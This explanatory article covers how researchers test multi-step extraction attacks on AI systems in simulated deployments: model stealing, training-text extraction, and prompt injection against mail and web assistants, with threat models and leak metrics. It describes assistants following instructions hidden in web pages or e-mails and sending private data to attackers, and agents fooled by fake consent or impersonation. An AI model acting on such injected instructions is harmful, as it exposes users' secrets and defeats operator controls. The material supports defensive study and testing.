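# Testing multi-step extraction attacks in simulated deployments before claiming real-world risk

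## What a multi-step extraction attack is, and what "feasible" means

An extraction attack is an attempt to obtain protected information from an AI system through access the attacker actually has. That access may be only a public chat window. The information may be a passage from the model's training text or a password a user gave to an AI assistant. Many extraction attacks are multi-step, meaning each step depends on the result of the one before, so one failed step can end the attack.

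Security researchers usually try these attacks first in a simulated deployment, a copy or imitation of the real system that they run themselves with data they control. They often use a small, freely available model in place of the one they are worried about. A successful attack there is informative, but researchers need further argument before they can make a claim about a commercial product with its own defences and users. The word "feasible" tends to obscure the need for that argument. Security writers use it in at least two senses, and readers from outside the field may understand it in a third, that the attack is likely.

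### What an attacker can take

Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from a very large body of examples. Such a model memorises some of those examples, and an attacker who finds the right prompt can get it to reproduce them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Carlini and colleagues recovered exact sequences from the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in this way. According to the survey, the average rate of memorisation may look low even though rare or oddly formatted text, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, comes out disproportionately often.

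An attacker may instead want the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. An attacker who had all of them could run the model privately. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but they take partial recovery seriously, especially where the model runs on a phone or another device that the attacker can hold. As one example, they cite Nazari and colleagues, who identified details of the internal design of language models running on such devices. A report of "stolen parameters" may therefore mean that the attacker recovered much less than the whole model.

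It is usually easier to copy what a model can do. Suppose that a company sends a competitor's model fifty thousand customer-service questions, records the answers and trains a cheaper model of its own on them. In the formal version that Zhao and colleagues give, the attacker chooses prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, collects the target's answers $M(x_i)$, and looks for the model whose own answers differ least from those:

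$$M' = \arg\min_{m \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(m(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures the difference between two answers and $H$ is the set of models the attacker could train. $N$ cannot exceed the query budget, the number of requests the attacker may make to the target. The formula does not require the copy to share any parameters with the original. The survey cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who made competitive copies of services built on BERT, an older language model from Google, using only queries.

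Private data held by an assistant is a different sort of target because the model need not have learned it in training. An assistant that manages somebody's e-mail can read the messages and may hold passwords for other services. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that acts on its user's own files and accounts. In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of its control interfaces exposed on the public internet and was able to read credentials for the connected applications from the assistant's configuration file, according to the American non-profit research organisation MITRE (2026). The hidden instructions that an operator writes for a chatbot also belong here because they are stored in the system, not in the model's parameters, though Zhao and colleagues put them in a separate category because well-made instructions are commercial assets.

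### The model and the system around it

An attacker's options depend a good deal on how the developer has released the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own machine, examine its internals and query it as often as their hardware allows. An API-only model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders reach it through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. They send a prompt and get a reply, and the developer can count, log, filter or refuse their requests.

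How much an attacker can learn from a reply also depends on its form. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from that distribution. Some APIs return only the text, while others also return some of the probabilities, which can help an attacker a lot. Suppose a model is completing a phone number, one digit per token. Each of the ten digits gets a probability of about 10% if the model is guessing, but the right digit may get 99% if it has memorised the number. An attacker who sees only the text gets one digit in either case, and has to ask many times to tell whether the model is guessing.

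Developers train models to refuse certain requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so it comes with every copy of the model. System safeguards are outside the model and include filters on prompts and replies, limits on the number of requests, permissions for which files a tool may open, monitoring, and staff who can close an account. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusal training but none of the safeguards that a company may have built around the same model.

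The deployed system is all of this together, as real users encounter it. It can be safer than the model alone, as when a filter blocks a reply that the model should not have written. It can also be less safe, as in the OpenClaw case, where the credentials were in a configuration file behind an interface open to the internet and refusal training could not have protected them.

### Why one step is not the attack

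Even the copying attack has three phases, which Zhao and colleagues list as generating queries, collecting responses and training the copy. If the operator closes the attacker's account halfway through collection, the attacker may have too few responses to train on, however clever the queries were.

The OpenClaw researcher obtained more than credentials. MITRE reports that the researcher prompted the assistant through its chat interface to invoke its "skills" (add-on abilities) and ended with root access, which is full administrator control, inside the container where the assistant ran. Extraction can also come in the middle of a longer attack. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes an exercise in which Microsoft teams attacked the company's Azure machine-learning service while it was in production. In the fourth phase they extracted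 the model and the data, which let them continue the attack. In the eighth they ran adversarial data, inputs designed to make a model go wrong, against the online service.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, hoping that an assistant will read it and send out its user's password. The assistant has to open the page, follow the hidden text, find the password, and send it out past any operator controls on outgoing data. If these steps succeed in a hypothetical 95%, 60%, 50% and 20% of the runs that reach them, the whole attack succeeds in 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.057 of all runs, or about 6%, but a researcher who tested only whether the model follows hidden text would report 60%.

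Multiplying the figures is valid because each is based only on the runs that passed the earlier steps. Testing a step separately may give a different figure. For example, if the researcher pastes the hidden instruction straight into the conversation, the model receives it whole and without surrounding text, whereas in the full attack it arrives in the middle of a long web page, possibly cut short by the tool that fetched it.

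Steps also differ widely in difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers cyberattacks by people who use AI rather than attacks on AI systems, but it divides an attack in the same way. It estimates that the probability of success is close to 100% for both reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and preparing the attacker's resources. A test that covered only those steps would produce a nearly perfect score without showing whether the attacker could get in.

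### Why researchers simulate

When a researcher attacks a live product and gets back what looks like a private address, the model may have made it up. Language models readily invent plausible details, and an outsider seldom has the training text or the user's files to check against. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true answer because they put it there. They usually plant a secret, such as a long random string, that is very unlikely to turn up by chance. Zhao and colleagues describe a version of this for training text, in which Parikh and colleagues inserted marked patterns into the training data and found that models leaked them at rates that correlated with how much the models had been exposed to them. An outsider could not establish this for a commercial product because they do not control the exposure.

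Simulation also lets researchers repeat an attack under the same conditions. Software that serves language models usually picks tokens partly at random, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next even when nothing has changed. On a live service, something may well have changed, because the company can replace the model or adjust a filter without telling anyone. In a simulation, the researcher can restore the starting state and run the whole chain a thousand times, then do the same with one filter switched off to see how much that filter was helping to stop the attack.

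Attacking a live assistant also puts real people's data at risk. A successful attack exposes someone's actual credentials to the researcher without that person's consent, and quite possibly leaves them in log files and screenshots. A simulated deployment avoids this because the user and the inbox are invented.

These seem to be good reasons to start with a simulation and test live systems later, with the owner's permission. But the control that makes a simulation's results clean also limits how far they generalize. The experimenters choose the secret, where it is stored and which filters are running, and those choices determine much of the outcome.

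### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, provides terms for describing the level of evidence for an attack. The catalogue distinguishes tactics, an attacker's aims at a given stage (collecting data, for example), from techniques, the ways of achieving them. In September 2025 MITRE added a "Technique Maturity" field to the catalogue's data. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the field's three levels by the evidence behind a technique's use.

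A technique is *feasible* if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which friendly testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is *realized* if an attacker has used it in a real-world incident. The ATLAS website now has a filter for these levels. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the filter as a way to help prioritize between emerging and mature threats.

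The Microsoft exercise fits the definition of "demonstrated" because colleagues attacked a real service in production. Simulated extraction tests will mostly support "feasible". Whether one supports a stronger claim depends on whether it is "realistic", which the definition leaves to judgement. A careful copy of a company's assistant, with the same permissions and with monitoring switched on, is much easier to call realistic than a chatbot with a planted password and no filters.

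MITRE grades techniques one at a time, so the grades of individual steps do not carry over to the chain they form. In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE lists harvesting credentials through an assistant's tools as demonstrated, and exfiltration through such tools (sending the data out) as realized, but this does not show that anyone has done one and then the other against a particular product. The grades are also not specific to a target. MITRE calls the techniques in that investigation fairly mature because people had already demonstrated or realized them elsewhere. If a researcher combines three realized techniques for the first time, in a laboratory simulation, it is therefore sensible to call the chain "feasible".

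### Likelihood and harm

None of the three levels is a probability, though MITRE proposes in the OpenClaw investigation to treat attack maturity as a "proxy for real-world likelihood". This makes some sense because attackers can often repeat what they have done once, but the proxy is rough. "Realized" means only that something has happened at least once. It doesn't measure how many attempts failed or how many systems are still exposed, and the definition doesn't provide for lowering the level when operators fix the weakness.

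The proxy can also mislead in the other direction. An attacker who copies a model through ordinary-looking queries may leave little trace. Zhao and colleagues mention continuing allegations that some AI developers have built their own models this way, and note that specific claims are disputed. Such attacks could be common well before anyone documents an undisputed case. To estimate their likelihood, one would want to know who has a use for the information, how many of them have the necessary access, what an attempt costs, and how often it gets through the defences in place.

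*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses "feasibility" in a sense close to that last item and different from MITRE's. For each ATLAS technique $t$, the framework divides the mitigations that ATLAS associates with $t$ into core and optional ones, and computes a feasibility level $F_t(s)$ from evidence $s$ about the system under assessment. It computes the impact $I_t$ independently, so each technique gets a pair, $(F_t(s), I_t)$. A technique that has worked in a laboratory might thus be feasible in MITRE's sense and still get a low feasibility level for a bank that has every relevant mitigation in place.

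It seems right to assess impact separately from feasibility for extraction attacks. The method that extracts a planted string from a test assistant might extract a lunch order or a hospital's login with about the same effort, but leaking the login would do far more harm. The harm from extracting training text also varies. If a model recites a well-known software licence word for word, that counts as extracting memorised text, but it harms no one.

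## Specifying the attacker and the claim before the experiment

No experiment could refute the claim that mail assistants can leak account numbers, because if a hundred attacks fail, somebody can reply that a better-informed or more patient attacker would have succeeded. To make the claim refutable, researchers have to describe the attacker in advance and set a success rate below which they will drop the claim. The description of the attacker is called the threat model, and it covers what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend.

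A researcher who writes the threat model after the experiment can easily define the attacker to fit whatever worked. For example, if the attack needed three thousand messages, the researcher can assume an attacker who can send that many.

### What the claim has to contain

The target should be a particular version of a model inside a particular system, with its active safeguards listed. Developers often update a model without changing its name, so "ChatGPT" does not identify a version. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found this kind of ambiguity in more than a fifth of them. It recommends giving the exact snapshot, such as the endpoint version or date of access. The protected information should be specified just as precisely, since "private data" could mean a user's first name or their bank login.

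*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to specify an attacker, by goal, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge covers what the attacker has or can observe, such as some of the training data. Capabilities cover what the attacker can alter or submit. Researchers tend to treat each of these as present or absent, though in practice a client may have access that the public lacks. Grosse and colleagues also want to include cost, because attackers only go ahead if they expect to gain more than they spend.

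Too little money, too little time, a cap on requests, or the risk of getting caught may each be enough to stop an attack. A student with a free account may have months to spare but only a few dozen requests a day. A rival company may be able to pay for millions of requests but need the results before its next product launch. Attackers also differ in how much they mind getting caught. Someone copying a model through a false account can open another, but an employee probing their own firm's assistant could lose their job, and might stop at the first warning.

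How strong the attacker should be depends on the purpose of the experiment. To show that a defence works, it makes sense to test it against a strong attacker, because if one who knows all about the defence fails, weaker attackers presumably will too. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend that tests of security tools that use machine learning, such as malware detectors, assume an attacker who adapts to the defence and, where possible, knows its internals. They judged the threat model at least partly inappropriate in more than half of the 30 papers they examined.

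To show that an attack is a practical danger, success by a weak attacker is better evidence than success by an all-knowing one. Stronger attackers can presumably do what a weak one can, whereas we learn little about ordinary attackers when an all-knowing one succeeds.

### What practitioners report

Grosse and colleagues studied how well published threat models match AI systems in use. Between April and July 2023, they circulated an anonymous 43-question survey among people who worked directly with AI models or data. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question and about half had models in production. Participants gave their background and their views on AI security, and described one of their AI projects. They reported whether third parties could access the project's training data, parameters, inputs and outputs, and how many outputs a third party could query over the model's lifetime.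 The researchers then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

Of the participants, 32.8% let outsiders submit queries and see the outputs, 25.1% gave no access to anything, and only 7.7% had made the model itself public. For queries, Grosse and colleagues used a review by Oliynyk and colleagues of 40 papers on model stealing (copying what a model can do).

| Queries | Participants whose model allows this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
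|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Of the 40 papers, 25 need between 100 and 100,000 queries, a range that only about 12% of participants reported. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker and recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch is somewhat less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries can also run where queries are unlimited. Counted that way, an attack needing 100 queries could run against about 29% of the participants' models, and one needing more than 100,000 against at most 17%. Needing the larger number of queries therefore reduces the set of exposed models by only about two fifths.

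They found a similar mismatch in research on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts a model's training data. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the data, but few practitioners got that much of their data from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it.

Grosse and colleagues also object that researchers test models in isolation, whereas companies run them inside larger systems. They take this point from earlier work and did not test it in their questionnaire. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats the point, also based on earlier studies, so it is not independent confirmation. The objection is still plausible, because testing the model alone would not have covered the OpenClaw case.

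Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with something like ChatGPT, and just over half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features (separate input values). The survey is therefore a better guide to the models that firms were building for themselves in 2023 than to chat assistants. The answers also cover only the channels that practitioners knew about. The survey provides no usable data on detection. Participants rated their chance of noticing an attack from 1 to 100, but the replies clustered around 50, and Grosse and colleagues judged them too uninformative to use.

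### Attackers with millions of queries

Later evidence about commercial chat models suggests that some attackers have far larger budgets than most of those 40 papers assume. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to copy its abilities. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google has reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. These figures come from companies with a commercial interest, but even if the MiniMax figure were ten times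 too high, the true number would still be over a million.

Anthropic's totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 requests per account would not have stopped the average one. A threat model should therefore give the query budget per attacker and say how many accounts the attacker can open. Detection did not stop these campaigns either. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that a new account replaced each one it banned, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copying with unrelated customer requests.

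These conditions can change within months. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data such attackers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, but it is a good reason to put a date on a threat model. Attacks could still be large, since a cut of that size would reduce a harvest of 16 million exchanges to between 160,000 and 1.6 million.

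All of this concerns attackers who want to copy a model's abilities and can use nearly every reply, whereas someone after one account number needs only one reply.

### Attackers who are too weak

*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) argues that researchers can also underestimate the attacker. Studies of training-text extraction often use a single model or a fixed form of prompt, but a real attacker can try several prompts and can often access several sizes and versions of a model that share training data.

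They tested this mainly on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They used five sizes, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, and repeated some tests on OLMo, another open family. For Pythia, they sampled 100,000 passages that every checkpoint under test had already been trained on. In the standard test, they gave the model 50 tokens from a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

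They then counted a passage as extracted if any combination of model and prompt produced it. Let $p$ be the opening text, $x$ the continuation, $\mathbb{G}$ the set of models and $\mathbb{F}$ the set of ways to modify the prompt. The combined measure is

$$CDM(\mathbb{G}, \mathbb{F}, p \,\|\, x) = \max_{Gen_i \in \mathbb{G},\; F_j \in \mathbb{F}} \mathbb{1}\big[Gen_i(F_j(p)) = x\big]$$

which is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. By construction, the combined rate can never be lower than the best single rate. What the experiment could show was the size of the gap, and there would have been no gap if the best setup had recovered everything that the others did.

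Longer prompts, larger models and later checkpoints all extracted more on average, but some passages were extracted only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint. Combining checkpoints had the largest effect of the three, raising the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of any single checkpoint. Combining two kinds of variation gave two to three times the rate of the base setup, and combining all three raised it further, though with diminishing gains. Masking or deleting random tokens in the prompt cut the extraction rate sharply and added very little to the combined total.

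In a separate test, More and colleagues tried to recover 2,000 pieces of personal information from the training data. The best single setup recovered 22.2% of them, combining model sizes recovered 31.0%, and combining checkpoints recovered 33.1%.

Developers often remove repeated passages from the training data to reduce memorisation. This deduplication lowered extraction rates, but the combined attack on the deduplicated models recovered about as much as the best single attack on the ordinary ones. A developer who tested with only one prompt and one checkpoint would therefore overestimate the protection.

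In other respects this threat model is generous to the attacker, who already has the text that comes just before the target passage and has checkpoints that few commercial developers publish. The attacker also needs more queries. The OLMo test used ten prompt lengths and eleven checkpoints, so trying every pair takes 110 attempts per passage. More and colleagues consider such numbers affordable, and point out that in September 2024 a $5 subscription tier allowed 500 requests a minute to GPT-4, or 720,000 a day. They concede that a real attacker would have to pay for the extra attempts and for checking the results, which the researchers could compare with the training text. The journal version by More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025) adds a case study on closed-source models, where an attacker has no published checkpoints.

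Making the attacker more realistic can therefore raise or lower the measured risk. A cap of 100 queries would rule out most of the model-stealing attacks in the review, while giving the attacker a second prompt or an older version of the model would raise the extraction rate in many studies. Both corrections can apply to the same experiment. With a 100-query cap, the attacker in the OLMo test could not finish all the attempts for a single passage.

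### A mail assistant with a planted account number

Consider an assistant that handles one user's e-mail. It reads incoming messages, can search the mailbox, and can send mail without asking the user to confirm. Researchers have planted an invented account number in an old message. The attacker can only send messages to the user's address, and needs four steps to succeed:

1. The assistant reads the attacker's message.
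2. It engages with the message, treating it as something to act on instead of ignoring or flagging it.
3. It retrieves the account number from the old message.
4. It sends the number to an address that the attacker controls.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published counterpart, a public contest in which participants wrote e-mails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message its user had not asked for. At the hardest level, that message had to contain a profit forecast from another e-mail in the mailbox. Participants could not see what the assistant wrote, and did not know its hidden instructions or the exact name of its mail-sending tool. But the organisers told them which defences were running and which stages each submission had passed, and did not penalise failure. In the main phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, about 1,270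 per team on average.

This is a sensible way to test defences, for the reason Arp and colleagues give, but it overstates what a stranger with an e-mail address could do. A stranger whose attack failed would usually hear nothing, and would not know whether a filter had caught the message or the assistant had read it and done nothing. Sending a thousand odd messages to one person would also probably attract attention.

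The threat model for the mail assistant describes a weaker attacker. The figures are invented.

| Item | Mail-assistant example |
|---|---|
| Target | One named model version in a simulated mail assistant, with its filters and monitoring on |
| Protected information | The planted account number, complete and correct |
| Access | Can send mail to the user; sees only what the assistant sends back |
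| Prior knowledge | The product's public documentation, but not its hidden instructions, filter settings or the contents of the mailbox |
| Query budget | 20 messages to the user |
| Money | $100 |
| Time | One week |
| Accepted risk of detection | Will lose a sender address, but gives up if the user or operator reacts |

The claim might then be that this attacker obtains the number in at least 1% of runs, where a run is a single message to a freshly restored copy of the assistant. If the measured rate is clearly lower, the claim fails. At a rate of 1%, about 18% of attackers who used all 20 messages would succeed at least once if the attempts were independent. Attempts on a real account would probably not be independent, since a user who notices the third message may block the fourth.

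If the attacker's $100 buys a subscription to the same product, they can set up their own mailbox and rehearse there for a week, seeing every reply, before sending the user anything. The limit of 20 messages would then apply only to the final attempt. Researchers who want to exclude rehearsal should say so in the threat model and have a reason to think that a real attacker couldn't buy the product.

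## Building the simulated deployment

The attacker in the mail-assistant example can only send mail to the user, so whether the account number leaks depends on every component that handles the message afterwards. Researchers simulating such a system start by listing these components. They then decide whether to run the real version of each one, imitate it or leave it out.

The table gives one hypothetical set of choices for the mail assistant. A team with more help from the operator could run more of the real parts instead of simulating them.

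| Part of the deployed system | In the simulation | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Run the named version | Little, unless the developer changes it during the test |
| Operator's hidden instructions | Imitate, unless the operator shares them | A guessed text may be stricter or laxer than the real one |
| Mailbox and search | Imitate with a database of 200 messages | The secret is easier to find than among 20,000 |
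| Mail-sending tool | Imitate; all mail goes to the researchers' own collector | No delivery failures or spam filters at the other end |
| Filters | Run with the operator's settings | Little |
| Monitoring and staff | Run the automatic alerts, omit the staff | Nobody closes an account or warns the user |
| The user | Imitate with scripted requests | A script never becomes suspicious |

Some of these drawbacks make the attack look easier than it is, and the guessed instructions could make it look either easier or harder, so researchers can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount.

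### A worked case with three agents

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) simulates a deployment in which AI agents, language models that act through software tools, hold private information and correspond on people's behalf. Each scenario starts from a privacy norm, a rule that one person should not pass certain information about a second person to a third through a given channel. In one scenario, an entrepreneur tells his lawyer what he is accused of, and the lawyer's pen pal tries to get the details from her by e-mail. A separate agent plays each person, with the lawyer's agent as the defender and the pen pal's as the attacker.

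The researchers ran real models in mock versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion that they had written. Each mock app has a database and a set of functions that an agent can call. A notification, such as a new e-mail, starts a round in which the agent thinks, acts and then waits for the next notification. Once the entrepreneur's agent has sent the information, the other two agents take turns until the attacker stops or the run reaches its limit on rounds or time.

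To leak anything, the lawyer's agent has to call one of those functions and include the sensitive text, which is closer to a real breach than a model repeating a secret in a chat window. The mock software is still much simpler than the real services, and a mock Gmail probably does little of what Gmail does with mail from strangers. Zhang and Yang tested only one defence, the defender's own instructions, and nobody in the simulation monitored the traffic.

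### Supplying the output of a missing part

Researchers sometimes leave out a component that is expensive to run and write its output themselves. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 ways a language model may give text more authority than it should, for example because the text came from another part of the same system. All the tests used plain text, with tools and file uploads switched off. To test instructions hidden in pictures, Schwarz skipped the optical character recognition (OCR) program that would extract the text and gave the model a string that such a program would plausibly have produced.

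This test is easy enough to repeat 50 or 100 times per model, but because it covers only one step, it can't measure how often the whole attack succeeds. For example, a real OCR program might garble many of the hidden instructions before the model sees them.

The tests did not cover nine of the 41 patterns, some of which depend on components that a text exchange could not represent. Schwarz calls these nine theoretical, labels them "no empirical benchmark in this work" and makes no empirical claim for them. One of them, unverified trust between modules, is close to the subject of the title, so without the label readers might assume that the experiments covered it.

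### Planting the secret

A planted secret should be easy for researchers to recognise and hard for the model to guess. An invented eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so if it turns up in an outgoing message, the assistant almost certainly got it from the mailbox. If each run uses a different number, researchers can also tell which run a leak came from.

A long random string would be even harder to guess, but a model that has learned to be careful with bank details may not treat forty random characters as private. The measured rate would then overstate how often account numbers leak. It seems better to use a realistic account number in an ordinary message, and to put a supplier's account number and a few order numbers elsewhere in the mailbox so that the assistant has to find the right one.

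Like many real secrets, the secrets in Zhang and Yang's simulation are statements in plain English, for example that the entrepreneur allegedly bribed an official. An agent can reveal them in other words, so a search for an exact string would miss some leaks. The researchers therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each of the defender's actions revealed any sensitive item. It agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 randomly sampled actions.

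Where the secret is stored determines which steps the test covers. In this simulation, the defender has to look the secret up in one of the mock applications before leaking it. But the researchers told the defender which application held the information, and told the attacker what to ask for. A stranger writing to a lawyer would often not know the information existed.

### Ordinary work and control runs

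If every message the assistant receives is an attack, an assistant that ignores all its mail gets a perfect score. Researchers can prevent this by also giving the assistant ordinary work. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the week's messages, and an accountant might ask for the account number for a good reason. Scripted work is tidier than a real person's mail, but it at least shows whether a defence stops the attack by making the assistant useless.

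Zhang and Yang switched off the entrepreneur's agent after it had handed over the information, so it could never consent to anything. This simplifies the scoring, because any sharing is wrong. But a defender who writes to the entrepreneur for permission never gets a reply, and the run counts as safe. The leak figures therefore don't measure how that defender would act if the entrepreneur did reply, perhaps after the attacker had deceived him too. The researchers assess helpfulness separately and leave scenarios with real consent to future work.

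A negative control is a run in which the attack or the secret is absent. For the mail assistant, researchers might replace the attacker's message with a harmless one and count how often the assistant sends the account number anyway. They might also keep the attack but remove the number, and count how often the scoring software wrongly records a leak. A positive control, in which the user asks the assistant to send the number to the accountant, is also useful. If the assistant can't do that, an attack may fail only because the assistant is unable to send the number.

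### From a web page to an outgoing request

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used negative controls in a test of a shorter chain, in which an assistant fetches a web page, follows an instruction hidden in it, and sends private data to the attacker's server. Everything ran locally. The assistant used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. One server supplied the malicious pages, and another recorded whatever the assistant sent to the attacker. The user always asked the assistant to summarise the page.

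The researchers put the instruction in one of four places: the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The assistant reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret either in one piece or in four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server.

In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the assistant never sent anything to the attacker's address. This check is weaker than it looks, because the harmless pages presumably didn't contain the address, so the assistant would have had to make it up. Pages that mentioned the address without asking the assistant to send anything there would have been a harder test.

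The 88% also counts any request, whether or not it contained the secret. When the instruction asked for the secret in one piece, the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. When it asked for four pieces, the rate fell to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues report only 15.8% for the first three requests together. This is impossible under their definition, since a run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three, so the figures for the split secret are hard to rely on.

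The set-up made the attack easy in some respects. The secret was already in the text given to the model, so the model didn't have to look it up, and the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) contained only the format for using tools. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the attacker. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because the attack instructions they hid were simple and a cleverer attacker would do better. Since the easy set-up raises the success rate and the simple attack instructions lower it, 88% is neither a lower nor an upper bound for a real product.

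They then tested each defence in 30 runs on a combination where the undefended attack always succeeded. A warning in the system prompt reduced the success rate to 66.7%. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference by itself, but combined with the warning it reduced the rate to 56.7%. An allow-list, which lets the assistant contact only approved addresses, stopped every attack. This was almost certain to happen, because the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker address that was clearly not on the list. The more informative result is that the assistant still tried to send the data in all 30 runs.

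### Logging each step

In 95% of the successful attacks in that experiment, the assistant's reply to the user looked harmless, so a researcher who logged only the replies would have missed nearly all of them. For the mail assistant, the log should include the incoming message, the text the model received, the model's output, every tool call, every filter decision and every outgoing message. With this record, a researcher can tell whether an attack failed because a filter blocked the mail or because the assistant never tried to send it, and credit the filter only in the first case.

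Some of Lan and colleagues' results show why raw tool calls are worth keeping. Recorded attempts fell from 100% of runs to 23.3% with a filter that checked outgoing web addresses for words such as "password", and to zero with one that checked for random-looking strings. A filter like this would normally see a request only after the model has written it, so it shouldn't affect how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings while the filter is on, but it is hard to see how the model could detect the filter. The raw calls might show whether the model behaved differently or the software counted attempts differently.

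An agent's written reasoning can help explain why a step is missing. Zhang and Yang learned from their agents' reasoning that a weaker model often failed to reply because it mishandled its tools, whereas a stronger one had become wary. However, they told their agents to think before acting. If the product's agents don't do this, the extra thinking may change the behaviour under test.

### Leak rate and leak velocity

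For their main test, Zhang and Yang used 100 scenarios and ran each 10 times, with GPT-4.1 mini playing all three agents. They report two measures. The leak rate is the share of runs in which the defender reveals at least one sensitive item. The leak velocity also accounts for how many items the defender reveals and how soon. A run scores 1 if the defender reveals everything in its first action and 0 if it reveals nothing. Leaks in later actions score in between, and count less the later they come. The researchers then average the scores.

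With basic instructions on both sides, the average velocity was 31.2%, although the defender's instructions included "Maintain highest privacy standards". This average reflects both how many runs leaked and how quickly they did so, so it is not the chance of a leak. An average of 30% could come from 100 runs in which 30 leaked everything at once and 70 leaked nothing, a leak rate of 30%, or from 100 runs that all leaked slowly enough to score 0.3 each, a leak rate of 100%.

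The velocity cannot exceed the leak rate, because no run scores more than 1 and runs without a leak score 0. The gap in this study was usually 5 to 10 percentage points. For instance, with the larger GPT-4.1 as the attacker, the velocity was 33.0% and the leak rate was 42.7%.

The gap was fairly small because most leaks came early. In the basic runs, the defender leaked something in its first action 27.1% of the time and in its second only 6.6% of the time. The conversations could go on for many rounds, but the defender usually failed by answering the first request.

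Velocity is mainly useful for comparing attacks during development, because it distinguishes quick successes from slow ones. Testing the mail-assistant claim that the attacker gets the number in at least 1% of runs requires measuring the attack's success rate.

### Searching for stronger attacks and defences

The results of a simulation with one fixed attack may depend more on that attack than on the system. Zhang and Yang therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improve the attacker's and the defender's instructions in turn. They used five scenarios in which the basic attack had extracted very little. For each scenario, they started with 30 versions of the attacker's instructions, ran each once, and had Gemini read the transcripts and rewrite the instructions. In each round, they ran the most promising version 10 more times. Whenever a version beat all earlier ones, they gave Gemini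 the most successful transcripts from the whole group to use in every rewrite. After 10 rounds, they kept the best attack for each scenario and searched for a single set of defender's instructions to stop all five.

The table gives the average leak velocity after each stage, first in the five search scenarios and then in the 100 test scenarios. For the test scenarios, a model adapted the attacks it had been shown as examples.

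| Attack | Defence | Five search scenarios | 100 test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General advice on privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| False claims of consent and urgency | General advice on privacy | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| False claims of consent and urgency | Confirm consent with the data subject | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Posing as the data subject | Confirm consent with the data subject | 42.2% | 17.6% |
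| Posing as the data subject | Check the sender's identity at each step | 7.1% | 2.9% |

Testing only the direct request in those five scenarios would have made the defender look nearly safe. The search also found an attack that human testers might not have bothered to try, in which the attacker posed as the data subject while writing from its own e-mail account. The researchers think this would never fool a person.

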